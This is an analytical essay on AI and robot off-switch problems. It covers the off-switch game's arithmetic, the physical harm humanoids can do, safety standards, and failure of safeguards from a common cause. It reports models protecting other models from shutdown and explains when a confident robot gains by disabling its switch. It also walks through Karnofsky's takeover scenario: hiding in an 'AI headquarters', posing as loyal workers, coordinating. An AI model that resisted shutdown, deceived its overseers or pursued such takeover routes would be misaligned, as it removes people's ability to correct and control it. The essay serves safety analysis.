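Something like the "Liar!" problem may have occurred in real models. In 2026 Potter and colleagues at the University of California found that AI models sometimes act to protect other models from being shut down, and do so more when they know other models are present in the test. The models might have been imitating the loyalty they found in human writing. The researchers suggested another possible cause, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say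 That* (2026) similarly suggests that training a model not to cause harm may have taught it to treat deleting another AI as harm. If so, a safety rule contributed to the models' resistance to people.

A better definition of harm is unlikely to solve this. Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to separate right from wrong behaviour formally without listing every case, much as lawmakers cannot write a law with no loopholes. A narrow rule may work better. The instruction that succeeded in DeepMind's test was also a ranking of commands, but it put allowing a shutdown first and did not ask the model to judge what counted as harm. However, a robot following this rule would also allow a shutdown when stopping was dangerous, such as halfway through lifting a patient out of bed.

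### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes a robot whose only purpose would be to bring about what people value, with no separate goal of protecting itself. It would begin uncertain about what people value and learn by observing their choices, so it would not need a complete list of rules. If someone reached for the off switch, the robot would take this as evidence that it was about to do something they did not want, which would give it a reason to let them turn it off.

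Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a game with one robot and one person. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. It puts the chance that its owner would be pleased at 0.6, and values that outcome at +10. There is a 0.4 chance that the papers matter to the owner, which would be worth −10. Acting at once is worth

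0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the robot waits, and the owner always judges correctly, she lets it go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by deferring, even without a rule about obedience, because the owner prevents an expected loss of 4.

Owners make mistakes, however. If this one makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case she faces, waiting is worth

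0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is still worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that the person judges it wrongly. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so the robot should defer whenever e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

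| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good will disable its off switch if it thinks its owner might stop it from helping her. It need not be hostile or attached to its own existence. The robot gains nothing by deferring to an owner with perfect judgment, and it loses by deferring to one who ever makes a mistake.

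A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the chance of a mistake fall as the stakes rise. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12% of the time.

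If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the action as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose choices are informative, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example of a negative gain is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

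### Objections to the proposal

A robot that has no idea what people want is useless, which limits how far uncertainty can serve as a remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a robot more willing to wait but less valuable to its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. This is a problem for general-purpose robots, which are attractive because they can do many things. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance uncertainty against usefulness.

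Learning can also make a robot less willing to defer. A robot that starts out 60% sure of its owner's wishes may be 99% sure after a year of watching her, and it will then defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that really is right 99% of the time needs less correction, but the robot may be overconfident or may lack some fact that the owner has, such as that a child is asleep under the papers. Russell proposes that the robot should never become completely certain, which rules out the last row of the table but not the row above it.

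*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human more realistically. The person communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate what she values before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, and even that may not be enough. The paper recommends against building robots on learning methods that ignore their own uncertainty.

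A person may also be too reluctant to use the off switch. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News Humans Have Trouble Killing Robots* describes an experiment in which people played a game with a robot for about eight minutes. They then heard an instruction over the intercom to switch it off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot immediately begged not to be switched off. People hesitated much longer when the robot had seemed intelligent, particularly if it had also been agreeable.

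In the game, this kind of error has a quite different effect from the toddler's. Suppose the household robot's owner never stops a good action but is so soft-hearted that she lets every bad one through. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch no longer protects anybody. Safety therefore requires someone willing to press the switch, as well as a working switch and a cooperative robot. Suppose instead that she stops every bad action but sometimes panics and stops a good one. If she blocks a fraction e of the good actions, waiting is worth 6 − 6e, and the robot starts to prefer bypassing her only when e exceeds two thirds.

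Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is seriously limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself whether to stop. A real household robot would have plenty of other sources, including its owner's messages and facial expressions. The model also covers only a single decision, whereas a real robot and its owner would face thousands.

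Russell admits further difficulties in learning what people value. People are irrational and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values, and they disagree with one another. Some are evil, and a robot should not learn to help them. In the game, the robot serves one person, whose judgement defines success. A dictator would want a perfectly deferential robot because it would serve his aims.

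Perhaps the most practical objection is that nobody knows how to give today's trained models the purpose that the game assumes. The robot in the game has no goal except to satisfy human values, and it revises its beliefs correctly. A language model controlling a robot dog has learned from human text and from rewards for finishing tasks, and telling it to be uncertain does not necessarily make it uncertain. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by making a machine indifferent to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this produces a robot with no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off, which would not be very useful.

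The game also combines waiting for permission with leaving the off switch connected, which a robot's owner would want to keep separate. Waiting takes time, and a warehouse that buys robots to save labour will not pay someone to approve every box. Leaving the switch connected costs almost nothing. A robot could work without asking and still stop when somebody pressed the button, but the game does not include that option, because a robot that acts at once also bypasses the person. Most customers would presumably prefer such a robot. Its developers would still have to train it to leave the button alone, even when it was confident and had nearly finished a task.

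## What would it take to overpower people?

A robot that resists being switched off matters only if it can overpower the people trying to stop it. Overpowering one person in a room may take very little, since a heavy machine can do serious harm just by falling over. Overpowering a society with police, armies and control of the electricity supply would take vast resources or a great deal of human help. Engineers have measured the harm a robot can do to a human body, but nobody has comparable evidence about societies, so claims about overpowering a society rest on estimates and analogies.

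### One robot against one person

A moving robot carries kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 70 kg humanoid running at 5 miles an hour (2.2 metres per second) carries about 175 joules. It would release far more by toppling over. If its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the energy is its mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop:

70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

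A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is also twice as wide and twice as deep, so it weighs eight times as much, or 560 kg. Its centre of mass also has twice as far to drop, so it releases sixteen times the energy when it falls, about 9,900 joules. A robot half as tall would weigh under 9 kg and release about 39 joules. A robot only 10% taller than the original would release 46% more energy. A person underneath would absorb only part of this energy, because the floor and the robot's frame would absorb some too.

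For a blow from a robot's arm, engineers work backwards from what the human body can stand. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the reasoning behind ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The model has two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the flesh. The force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, which happens at the moment when both masses are moving at the same speed. The fastest the robot may safely be moving when it hits is

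v = (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here F is the greatest force the body part can take, k is the stiffness of the flesh, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, or how much of each takes part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, although it weighs about 1.4 kg, because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. It gives a thigh an effective mass of 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back from the blow.

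As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a forearm can take 150 newtons and has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre. The formula then gives the following speed limits.

| Robot's effective mass | Forearm free to recoil | Forearm pinned against a table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.68 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 30 kg | 0.55 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

Making the robot ten times heavier lowers the speed limit by only a fifth if the person's arm can recoil, but by more than two thirds if the arm is trapped, because the flesh then has to absorb all the robot's energy. ISO/TS 15066 leaves this difference out of its collision model, but it allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second as for sustained ones, which would double the speeds in the middle column. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the stricter formula wherever a robot could trap somebody.

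The force limits come partly from researchers at the University of Mainz, who pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to measure how much force caused pain. Pain begins well before injury, so the limits are cautious for healthy adults, but they may be less cautious for a toddler or someone with brittle bones. The limits are also based on a contact area of about one square centimetre. Spreading the same pressure over two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed, so padding helps, but a robot with soft hands becomes dangerous again when it picks up a screwdriver.

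In the forearm example, the flesh can store about 0.28 joules before it hurts. The falling humanoid releases roughly 2,200 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the harm, because a falling robot lands on a much larger area and partly on the floor. But slowing a humanoid's arms still doesn't protect people from its weight if it falls on them.

### What the safety standards limit

In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. The new edition divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg object) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are in Class II, which includes the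 vast majority of robots, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety.

Manufacturers can build robots stronger than Class I allows. These fall into Class II, which doesn't limit strength but requires functions such as the emergency stop to be more reliable. A car plant, for example, needs arms that can swing a door into place, and it keeps people out of the arms' way. The force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066, now in ISO 10218-2, apply where people and robots may touch.

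ISO has also stopped using the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that the new edition refers to collaborative applications instead, because a robot's safety depends on what it is doing and where. Zanella and colleagues worry that the old term leads people to assume a robot sold for working alongside them is harmless.

The standard also excludes many of the robots that might frighten people. The first part does not cover military and police robots, service robots that deal with the public, or household products. The second part, on installing robots in a workplace, does not cover places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). Other standards cover some of these machines, but a robot designed to overpower people would not be built with a 50-newton limit.

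Existing rules fit humanoids badly, even in factories, because humanoids have to keep moving to stay upright. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is bolted down or stays upright without effort. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry. Work on the new standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which makes robot components and takes part in the drafting. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft for self-balancing industrial robots, but companies were already shipping thousands of humanoids without an agreed standard for how they should fall.

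### Robots designed to lose a fight

In August 2021 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build a humanoid robot and said that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it", The Drive reported. The robot would weigh 125 pounds (57 kg), according to DroneDJ (2021), and would carry 45 pounds, lift 150 and run at five miles an hour, according to Fortune (2021). These were targets for a machine that did not yet exist. Musk hoped to have a prototype the following year and warned that it probably wouldn't work at first.

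This promise was reasonable for a healthy adult, since five miles an hour is a slow jog and plenty of people can lift more than 150 pounds. But small children and many older people could not outrun such a robot, and a sleeping person could not get away from it. Five miles an hour is also about nine times the Class I speed limit. Holding up a 45-pound load of shopping takes about 200 newtons, four times the Class I force limit, so a robot that could do this would be too strong for Class I.

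Musk said Tesla was setting the limits "on a mechanical level", which is the right place for them. A hacker or a software update could remove a speed limit that exists only in software, but neither could make the robot run faster than its motors and gears allow.

Light arms and rounded edges reduce the harm from a robot's blow whatever its software does. A robot with more joints than its task requires can also take a posture that puts less of its weight behind a likely collision, much as a person can reach out with a bent elbow instead of a locked one. A virtual energy tank limits how much energy the controller can add to the robot. Each movement that adds energy drains the tank, and when it is empty the controller can add no more. Engineers have to limit power as well, because releasing even a modest amount of energy all at once can cause a sudden, dangerous movement. Posture control and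 energy tanks depend on software, so they protect people much better from accidents than from a deliberate attack by the robot.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, an American company that makes humanoids, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that, according to Gruendel, the Figure 02 robot moved at superhuman speed in his tests and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he estimated was more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch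 gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked.

Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. According to the complaint, the company gave him a vague reason at the time, a "change in business direction" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). The claims about force are hard to assess without the test data, because pain thresholds vary with the body part and the area of contact, and the same blow produces a larger force on a hard test plate than on flesh. They are still plausible, since industrial arms have been strong enough to kill since the 1970s and a humanoid needs a fair amount of strength to do a factory worker's job.

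Ordinary engineering can therefore produce a robot able to overpower one unarmed person, whatever the court decides about Figure. Such a robot would already meet the condition if the power to prevail meant only that, but the person can call for help, and the robot then has to deal with whoever comes.

### Many machines against a society

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat everyone on Earth, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He sets aside why they would want to. He asks readers to assume that people somehow keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win.

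Karnofsky starts by noting that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He takes his estimates from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first system able to do any remote worker's job will arrive around 2036. Its developer could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve members of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, until there were billions of copies.

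Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most governments would take that threat seriously even though these people could not physically attack anyone. But they would still need somebody on Earth to do the physical work, which the argument does not account for.

Hundreds of millions of AI copies could do a lot of work, but they would have few robot bodies to fight with. If companies shipped 50,000 humanoid robots in a year, 300 million copies would have one new body for every 6,000 of them. To build more, they would need factories, metals, motors and batteries, and suppliers would notice the orders. Karnofsky expects people to solve much of this problem for them, because companies would profit from installing AI throughout the economy and would give it control of vehicles,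 robots and perhaps military drones. In his scenario, the AI systems would behave well while their numbers grew and wait until they could win.

Karnofsky acknowledges that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off their servers, so he describes how the systems might first acquire an "AI headquarters", where they could run safely and build equipment. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent property for them, which would make the site look like any other business. They might exploit security flaws to make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. Or they might strike a deal with a government. A headquarters with enough weapons and allies could deter an attack, as many small countries do.

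A rough calculation shows that some of these hiding places are more plausible than others. If each copy used 100 watts, 300 million copies would need 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors and far too much to hide in a rented warehouse. But 100,000 copies, as many workers as a big technology company employs, would need only 10 megawatts, about what a large factory might use. Copies in a secret headquarters could therefore do a great deal of research and planning, but the headquarters would struggle to hold most of the population that Karnofsky's argument relies on. The rest would have to stay in data centres that people know about, disguised as loyal workers.

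Making equipment is harder to hide than making plans, as AI Impacts argued about chips, but a drone factory with a licence and a government contract might not arouse suspicion. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario could also take over equipment people had already built, or research biological weapons, so they might not need a large industry of their own. He expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because revolutions often go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

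Karnofsky's most demanding assumption is that AI systems would coordinate. Many companies and governments will have AI systems, and these might keep each other in check. He answers that the total on each side is what matters if the AI systems all have different goals from people and are willing to work together. This answer assumes that they would cooperate but gives little reason to believe it. An AI system that invited another to join a revolt would risk being reported. Copies of a single model would probably find it easiest to trust one another, while models from rival companies might have little in common beyond not being human. Karnofsky has shown that a united population of AI systems could be a match for humanity, particularly after people had given it much of the economy to run, but whether AI systems would unite remains open.

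### When winning is not certain

An AI system that was certain to succeed in overpowering people would have little reason to hold back. Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument assumed systems with a strong grasp of power, has since examined what changes when success is less certain. He points out that the classic warnings about AI tend to assume that a machine could take over very easily, by many routes. Without that assumption, whether a takeover is worth attempting depends on how likely the machine is to fail, how bad failure would be, and what it could get by cooperating.

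A simplified version of his account fits in one line. An AI system that weighs its options rationally attempts a takeover when

p × S + (1 − p) × F − c > B

Here p is the AI system's chance of a successful takeover, S is how much it values success, F is how much it values what happens after a failed attempt, and c is how strongly it objects to the steps along the way, such as lying or killing. B is how much it values the best outcome it can get without a takeover. Suppose S is 100.

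| The AI system's situation | B | F | c | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with cooperation, no fear of failure | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Content with cooperation, failure very bad | 80 | −100 | 0 | 90% |
| The same, with some objection to the methods | 80 | −100 | 15 | 97.5% |
| Poor prospects if it cooperates, failure very bad | 20 | −100 | 0 | 60% |

With these numbers, a system that is content and mildly averse to deception would try to overpower people only if it were almost certain of winning. If its objection to the methods were worth more than 20, it would not try even if victory were guaranteed. People's treatment of the system also matters, because a system with little to lose will accept much worse odds, as the last row shows.

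Carlsmith also thinks that imperfect training is more likely to prevent a takeover when a machine has few ways to achieve one. A machine with a hundred ways to take over can look for one it wasn't trained to avoid. If it can take over only by breaking into data centres and lying to people, a strong aversion to those two things may be enough to stop it. A robot also has less reason to take over if it cares only about the near future. One that cares only about delivering a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a year.

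Limiting a robot's strength and using good locks make an attack less likely to succeed, and therefore less attractive to a system that can judge its chances. Something similar may explain why people who disagree deeply about how to live seldom try to seize everything from each other. Most of them would fail, and they have comfortable alternatives.

Deterrence of this kind works only on a machine that estimates its chances reasonably well, which Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument. An overconfident system might attack at hopeless odds and kill many people before losing. A system might also correctly judge that its chances were improving and decide to wait. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing any single AI system from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing several systems with different values from combining. Karnofsky has a similar worry, and fencing off each machine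 separately does little to address it.

### Weak bodies, small numbers and no weapons

Making a robot physically weak is the most dependable way to protect someone sharing a room with it, because this works against accidents, hackers and hostile software. It is much less useful against an organised attack. Fifty newtons of force is enough to turn a key, press a launch button or pull the trigger of most pistols, and a weak robot driving a lorry can use the lorry's strength. Customers will also pay for stronger robots, and a rule that every robot must be weaker than its owner would exclude most of the heavy work that people would like to stop doing.

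Limiting the number of robots would help more at the scale of a society. If the world had a million humanoids, people would outnumber them by about 8,000 to one, but a few thousand robots around one power station or parliament could still outnumber the guards. Ten thousand robots controlled by the same software would also be a greater threat than ten thousand that cannot communicate. A government could count robots fairly easily, as it counts cars. It would have more trouble limiting copies of an AI system, which need computers but no new bodies.

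Keeping weapons away from robots removes their most direct means of overpowering people. Being able to outrun a robot that moves at five miles an hour gives people little protection if it is armed. A ban on arming civilian robots would cost most businesses nothing, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at the robots. However, the ban would not apply to armies, which own most of the weapons of concern, and robots without guns would still have access to vehicles, tools and industrial chemicals. A rule that keeps AI systems from controlling weapons people already have may be more valuable, because the AI systems Karnofsky describes could take over a drone fleet without manufacturing anything.

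### How to stop a robot, and when not to

A large red button usually triggers a robot's emergency stop. Pressing it breaks an electrical circuit, so a cut wire also stops the robot. Many robot arms have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so they engage when the arm loses power. Releasing the button must not restart the robot. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock, which keeps the robot still until somebody deliberately starts it, among the new requirements of ISO 10218.

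Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the robot but leaves the power on so it can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could move again.

No robot stops instantly. If one moving at 2.2 metres per second slows evenly to a halt in half a second, it travels another 55 centimetres, which may be enough to hit the person pressing the stop button. The 2025 standard therefore adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. For robots without those functions, manufacturers have to measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach.

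Stopping a robot can be dangerous. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding or sag under its own weight. The new standard requires manufacturers to keep the arm in a safe position when the power fails and to deal with stored energy, such as compressed air or a loaded spring. A robot that freezes while pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing, so the safe action is for the robot to back away.

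Balancing robots make the problem worse because they fall when their power is cut. A 70 kg humanoid, like the falling weight at the start of this section, could hit someone beside it with 620 joules of energy. It would be safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before switching off, but that requires working sensors, motors and software, and the software may be what has gone wrong. The button on Palisade's robot dog also depended on software.

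People designing a fail-safe for a humanoid therefore have to choose between a switch that works whatever the software does but may drop the robot on someone, and a gentler stop that the software could block. A reasonable compromise would be a separate controller that only lowers the robot to the ground, and a timer that cuts the battery a few seconds later regardless. The main software could not change either one, but the robot could still do harm during those few seconds.

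An off switch poses a further problem for military users because, as Singer told Gizmodo, an enemy would want to use it too. Moving the switch to a distant headquarters keeps it out of the enemy's hands but makes it depend on radio. If the robot stops whenever it loses the signal, an enemy can disable it by jamming the radio, but if it keeps going, its own side can't stop it when the radio is jammed or the aerial breaks. An army that expects jamming will be tempted to let the robot keep going.

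Civilian owners face a milder version of this choice. A stop button that any passer-by can reach makes a delivery robot safer for pedestrians but also easier to rob. Its owner can tolerate unwanted stops because the worst result is usually a late delivery, whereas soldiers may die if an armed robot stops in battle.

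## Do the safeguards fail together?

An army that lets its robots keep going when an enemy jams the radio has weakened its off switch. It has to rely more on the robots' training and on their need for fuel. That may seem tolerable, because a takeover that requires all three conditions cannot happen while even one safeguard holds. Suppose each of the three safeguards has a one in ten chance of failing over some period. If nothing links the failures, the chance that all three fail is

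0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three rather poor safeguards therefore seem to protect as well as one very good one, and with a fourth of the same quality, the chance of all failing at once would drop to one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that a single event, with a probability of 0.02, would defeat all three. A hostile group might seize the company that trains the robots, repairs them and runs their off switch. Each safeguard still fails one time in ten overall, so this event causes a fifth of its failures. When the event does not happen, each safeguard fails separately with probability

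(0.1 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

and the overall chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about twenty times higher than before, although an engineer testing each safeguard separately would find its failure rate unchanged.

| Probability of the common cause | Probability that all three fail | Multiple of the figure for unlinked failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 1 |
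| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0059 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0107 | 10.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.0205 | 20.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0501 | 50.1 |

When a single event can defeat all the safeguards, adding or improving safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. Adding a fourth that the same event would defeat lowers the total probability of failure only from 0.0205 to 0.0200. Making each of the three ten times less likely to fail by itself has about the same effect, but halving the chance of the shared event almost halves the total.

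The common cause also means that when people discover one failed safeguard, they should think it more likely that the others have failed too. If the failures are unlinked, the chance that the other two have also failed is one in a hundred. With the common cause in the example, it is about one in five.

### Three hydraulic systems in one tail

When several safeguards fail together because of one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) study these failures in the software that controls nuclear plants. They break each failure down into the shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", which is whatever exposes several components to that cause.

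United Airlines Flight 232 was a DC-10, an airliner with three independent hydraulic systems to move the control surfaces on its wings and tail. On July 19, 1989, a fan disk burst in the tail engine, and the debris damaged all three systems, which ran through the tail, according to *McDonnell Douglas D-10* by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The pilots could barely steer, and did so by giving the remaining engines different amounts of power. They reached Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed while trying to land. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, according to *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* by the NTSB, which investigated the crash.

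Just after the crash, the director of a private safety institute told reporters that design engineers expected an aircraft to lose all three systems about once every 300 years (Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*). Such an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about what the systems share. NASA (2008) used the crash as a lesson for its own designers. The flight manual explained what to do if one or two hydraulic lines failed, but not all three, and the pilots had never trained for losing all three. NASA concluded that critical systems "must protect against single credible failures nullifying redundancy" (the use of spares).

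Nuclear plants rely heavily on spares, and the American regulator, the NRC, has found that common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable. Its examples are the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1985 incident at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, where a reactor lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater supplies. The more spares a system has, the more its remaining risk comes from whatever they share. If ten pumps each fail 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in a hundred billion billion. If one in a hundred of each pump's failures comes from a cause that stops them all, the chance rises to about one in ten thousand.

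*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to software, comparing seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven ways they can fail. If all the techniques failed in the same circumstances, using several would protect people no better than using one.

The safeguards on robots differ from one another more than the DC-10's hydraulic systems did, so a single accident is less likely to disable them all. For example, a flaw in a robot's training does not affect its fuel supply. But an intelligent machine, or a person who has hijacked one, could deliberately attack each safeguard in turn, whereas flying debris hits things by chance.

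### How one condition can bring about another

Singer conceded that a superintelligent machine could get round every safeguard. For example, it could gain independence by designing repair robots or recruiting people to repair it. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Bess imagines a robot that keeps redesigning itself until its makers no longer recognise it. He argues that any truly autonomous robot would eventually bypass its fail-safes and reinterpret Asimov's laws to suit itself. That claim is overstated, because a highly intelligent machine may still lack a spare motor or be unable to reach a switch behind a wall.

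An AI system's capability can make safeguards more likely to fail together even if it doesn't guarantee that they all fail. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and nine in ten of its AI systems are ordinary while the tenth is unusually capable. Each safeguard fails 5% of the time against the ordinary systems and 55% of the time against the capable one, and within each group the failures are independent. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time on average. If failures were independent across all systems, all three safeguards would fail together 0.1% of the time. They actually do so about 1.7% of the time, nearly seventeen times as often, and almost all of those cases involve the capable system. A company that had tested its safeguards only on ordinary systems would greatly underestimate this risk.

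Dependence can also affect inclination, since a self-preserving machine might, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out, have an incentive to stop needing people who can switch it off. It would gain more from this if the threat of shutdown were greater. Suppose a robot could run for 30 years and would serve its goal better the longer it ran. With a 10% chance of permanent shutdown each year, it could expect to complete about 9 years, so removing the threat would gain it about 21. With a 1% yearly chance, it could expect about 26 years and would gain only about 4.

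Even a tightly controlled robot would still defeat its own aims by attacking its mechanics while it needs them, as AI Impacts argued. A patient robot would do better to behave well until it is independent, and companies that want to save on repairs would help it get there. Dependence might therefore keep such a robot peaceful for years, then quite suddenly stop doing so. That could happen before robots can do everything themselves, if Cotra is right that a few thousand coerced workers might be enough.

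### Could restraints make robots hostile?

In *Sci-Fi AI*, the philosopher LaBossiere suggests that the safeguards themselves could make robots hostile. People might build robots to follow rules like Asimov's, or to have no wish for freedom. LaBossiere warns that these restraints could fail, and robots that overcame them might be "more resentful" for having been restrained.

He starts from what he calls a paradox, that companies want workers as able as humans but also want to own them. A machine that able would seem to deserve the same moral status as a person, and would probably know it. But if a company had to pay its robots and give them time off, it might as well employ people, except for jobs too dangerous for them.

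One could reply that resentment is a human feeling, and a robot need not have it. A chess program does not resent being closed in the middle of a game. Sienicki and Sienicki think that asking whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, since a machine can be dangerous without malevolence, as Russell's coffee robot would be. If they are right, restraints are unlikely to backfire in the way LaBossiere describes.

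LaBossiere would partly agree, since one safeguard he considers is designing robots that cannot feel resentment. But it is hard to check that the designers have succeeded. A language model trained on human writing has processed many stories about slaves who rebel, and it might act out resentment without feeling any, which could still endanger its owner.

Even if LaBossiere is right that restraints make robots resentful, a restraint that holds does no harm, because his robots become dangerous when they get free. The worrying case is a restraint that causes resentment and then fails. If an off switch failed in this way, it would also bring out the robot's inclination to harm, so two safeguards would fail together. LaBossiere thinks a robot rebellion is unlikely and compares it to being killed by an alligator in Maine, but he still thinks people should take steps to avoid one.

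### Commercial pressure and shared software

Commercial pressure weakens all three safeguards whether or not robots have feelings. A customer wants a robot that finishes its work despite obstacles, goes for months without a mechanic and can lift heavy loads. These are reasonable things to want, but each makes one of the conditions a little more likely to be met.

Bess describes the conflict as a choice between rigidly limited machines, which are less useful, and autonomous ones, which people cannot control. He would postpone the autonomous kind until people were completely certain they were harmless, but no car or medicine could meet that standard. The choice is also less stark than he suggests, because a warehouse robot can decide how to stack boxes without controlling its battery switch.

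Companies do not always decide about each safeguard separately. A manufacturer that was behind schedule and short of money might shorten its safety tests, let the motors use more force and leave out the separate stop controller. An inspector who treated these as three unrelated risks would underestimate the danger, because the same delays and lack of money could cause all three.

Shared software can also make a whole fleet of robots fail at once. If a thousand robots all run different programs, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year, about ten will go wrong in a typical year, and the other 990 can keep working or help contain them. If all thousand run the same program, again with a 1% chance of a serious fault, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year every robot goes wrong. Both fleets average ten faulty robots a year, but only the second could have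 enough of them faulty at the same time to overwhelm a town.

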